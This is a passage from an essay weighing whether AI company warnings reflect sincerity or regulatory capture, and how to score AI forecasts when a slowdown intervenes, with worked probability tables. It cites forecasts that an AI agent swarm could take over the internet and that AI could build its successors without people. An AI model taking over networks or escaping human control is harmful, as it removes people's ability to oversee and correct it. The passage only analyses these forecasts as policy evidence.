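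Others suspect regulatory capture, meaning that the companies want regulation that serves them instead of restraining them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls this the most popular cynical explanation, though he thinks all such explanations are false. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slowdown that preserves the companies' current ranking benefits the leader most. Amodei himself said an advantage of coordinated pacing was that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

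The November plan only partly fits this suspicion. Mandatory audits and risk assessments would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, but the waiting period would burden most whoever had the strongest model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and wouldn't let companies escape liability by complying with the federal one. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

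The main evidence that the leaders are sincere, as Alexander points out, is that they gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products. It is much weaker evidence for their dates, because researchers can fear extinction at some point without expecting an internet takeover by next September. People who sincerely warn of a danger also have a reason to choose an early date, as do advertisers and companies seeking favourable rules, because legislators are more likely to act on a threat one year away than on one ten years away. Readers should therefore discount the dates somewhat,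 even if they are sure that Amodei believes in the danger.

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company sets an example from near the front of the field and rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that this also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence. His objection could be fair even if every warning was sincere. Most likely, Amodei and Pachocki believe their warnings, but competition keeps them from doing much in response.

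### Scoring a forecast after a slowdown

If an AI company forecasts a milestone and asks for a slowdown, and the slowdown happens, the company can credit the slowdown when the milestone doesn't arrive on time, even if its forecast was wrong. Similarly, an engineer who wrongly warns that a dam will fail can take credit if the owners repair it and it stands. Most of the companies' forecasts are also too vague to score.

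| Forecast | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully trains its successor (Clark, May) | over 60% | end of 2028 |
| the world will need to pace AI (OpenAI, July) | "may" | "at some point" |
| a swarm could take over the internet (Amodei, September) | "could" | March to September 2027 |
| AI builds successors without people (Amodei, November) | "may" | "near future" |

Amodei's September forecast could be made scorable by giving it two probabilities in advance, one for a world that slows down and one for a world that doesn't. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic give these chances that AI agents will have the ability he described by September 2027:

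| | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 40% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 2% |

If the companies slow down, the first column is void, like a conditional bet whose condition fails, and only the second column is scored. If the ability then doesn't appear, the sceptic wins log₂(0.98 ÷ 0.85) = 0.21 bits on the scale Paul Christiano used for his Olympiad bet. Without a slowdown, the sceptic would have won log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.60) = 0.66 bits. The slowdown therefore removes about two thirds of the evidence against the worried forecaster, but it doesn't provide any evidence in the forecaster's favour.

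The forecaster may still want to claim "we were right, but it was prevented". That is a separate claim, and the forecaster's own figures don't support it very well. Assume that a slowdown never causes the ability to appear. Out of 100 possible futures, it then appears in 15 whether or not the companies slow down, and in another 25 only if they don't. After a slowdown in which it hasn't appeared, the chance that the slowdown prevented it is

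(0.40 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 29%.

So even someone who trusted the forecaster completely should think the ability probably wouldn't have appeared anyway. On the sceptic's figures, the chance that it would have is 3%.

Other evidence could greatly strengthen the claim that a forecast failed because of the slowdown. Test results from before the slowdown might show that models were getting close to the predicted ability. A company that refused to slow down might reach it on time, or the ability might appear soon after the limits end. Evaluators inside the companies could record test results before anyone knows how the forecast will turn out, so that nobody can pick only the favorable ones afterwards.

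Amodei's forecast was about what a swarm could do, not whether one would attack. Better monitoring might stop an attack, so a year without one wouldn't prove him wrong. But monitoring wouldn't explain why models still lacked the ability, and evaluators can test for that in a sealed environment without harming anyone.

Finally, the forecaster has to say in advance what counts as a slowdown, or any small delay could serve as an excuse. A six-week delay at one company can move Amodei's deadline from September to late October 2027 at most. If models still can't do what he described by the spring of 2028, Anthropic's delay won't explain it. A legal wait of 90 days for every company would explain a late result much better. Over four generations of models, it could delay the milestone Clark forecast by up to a year.
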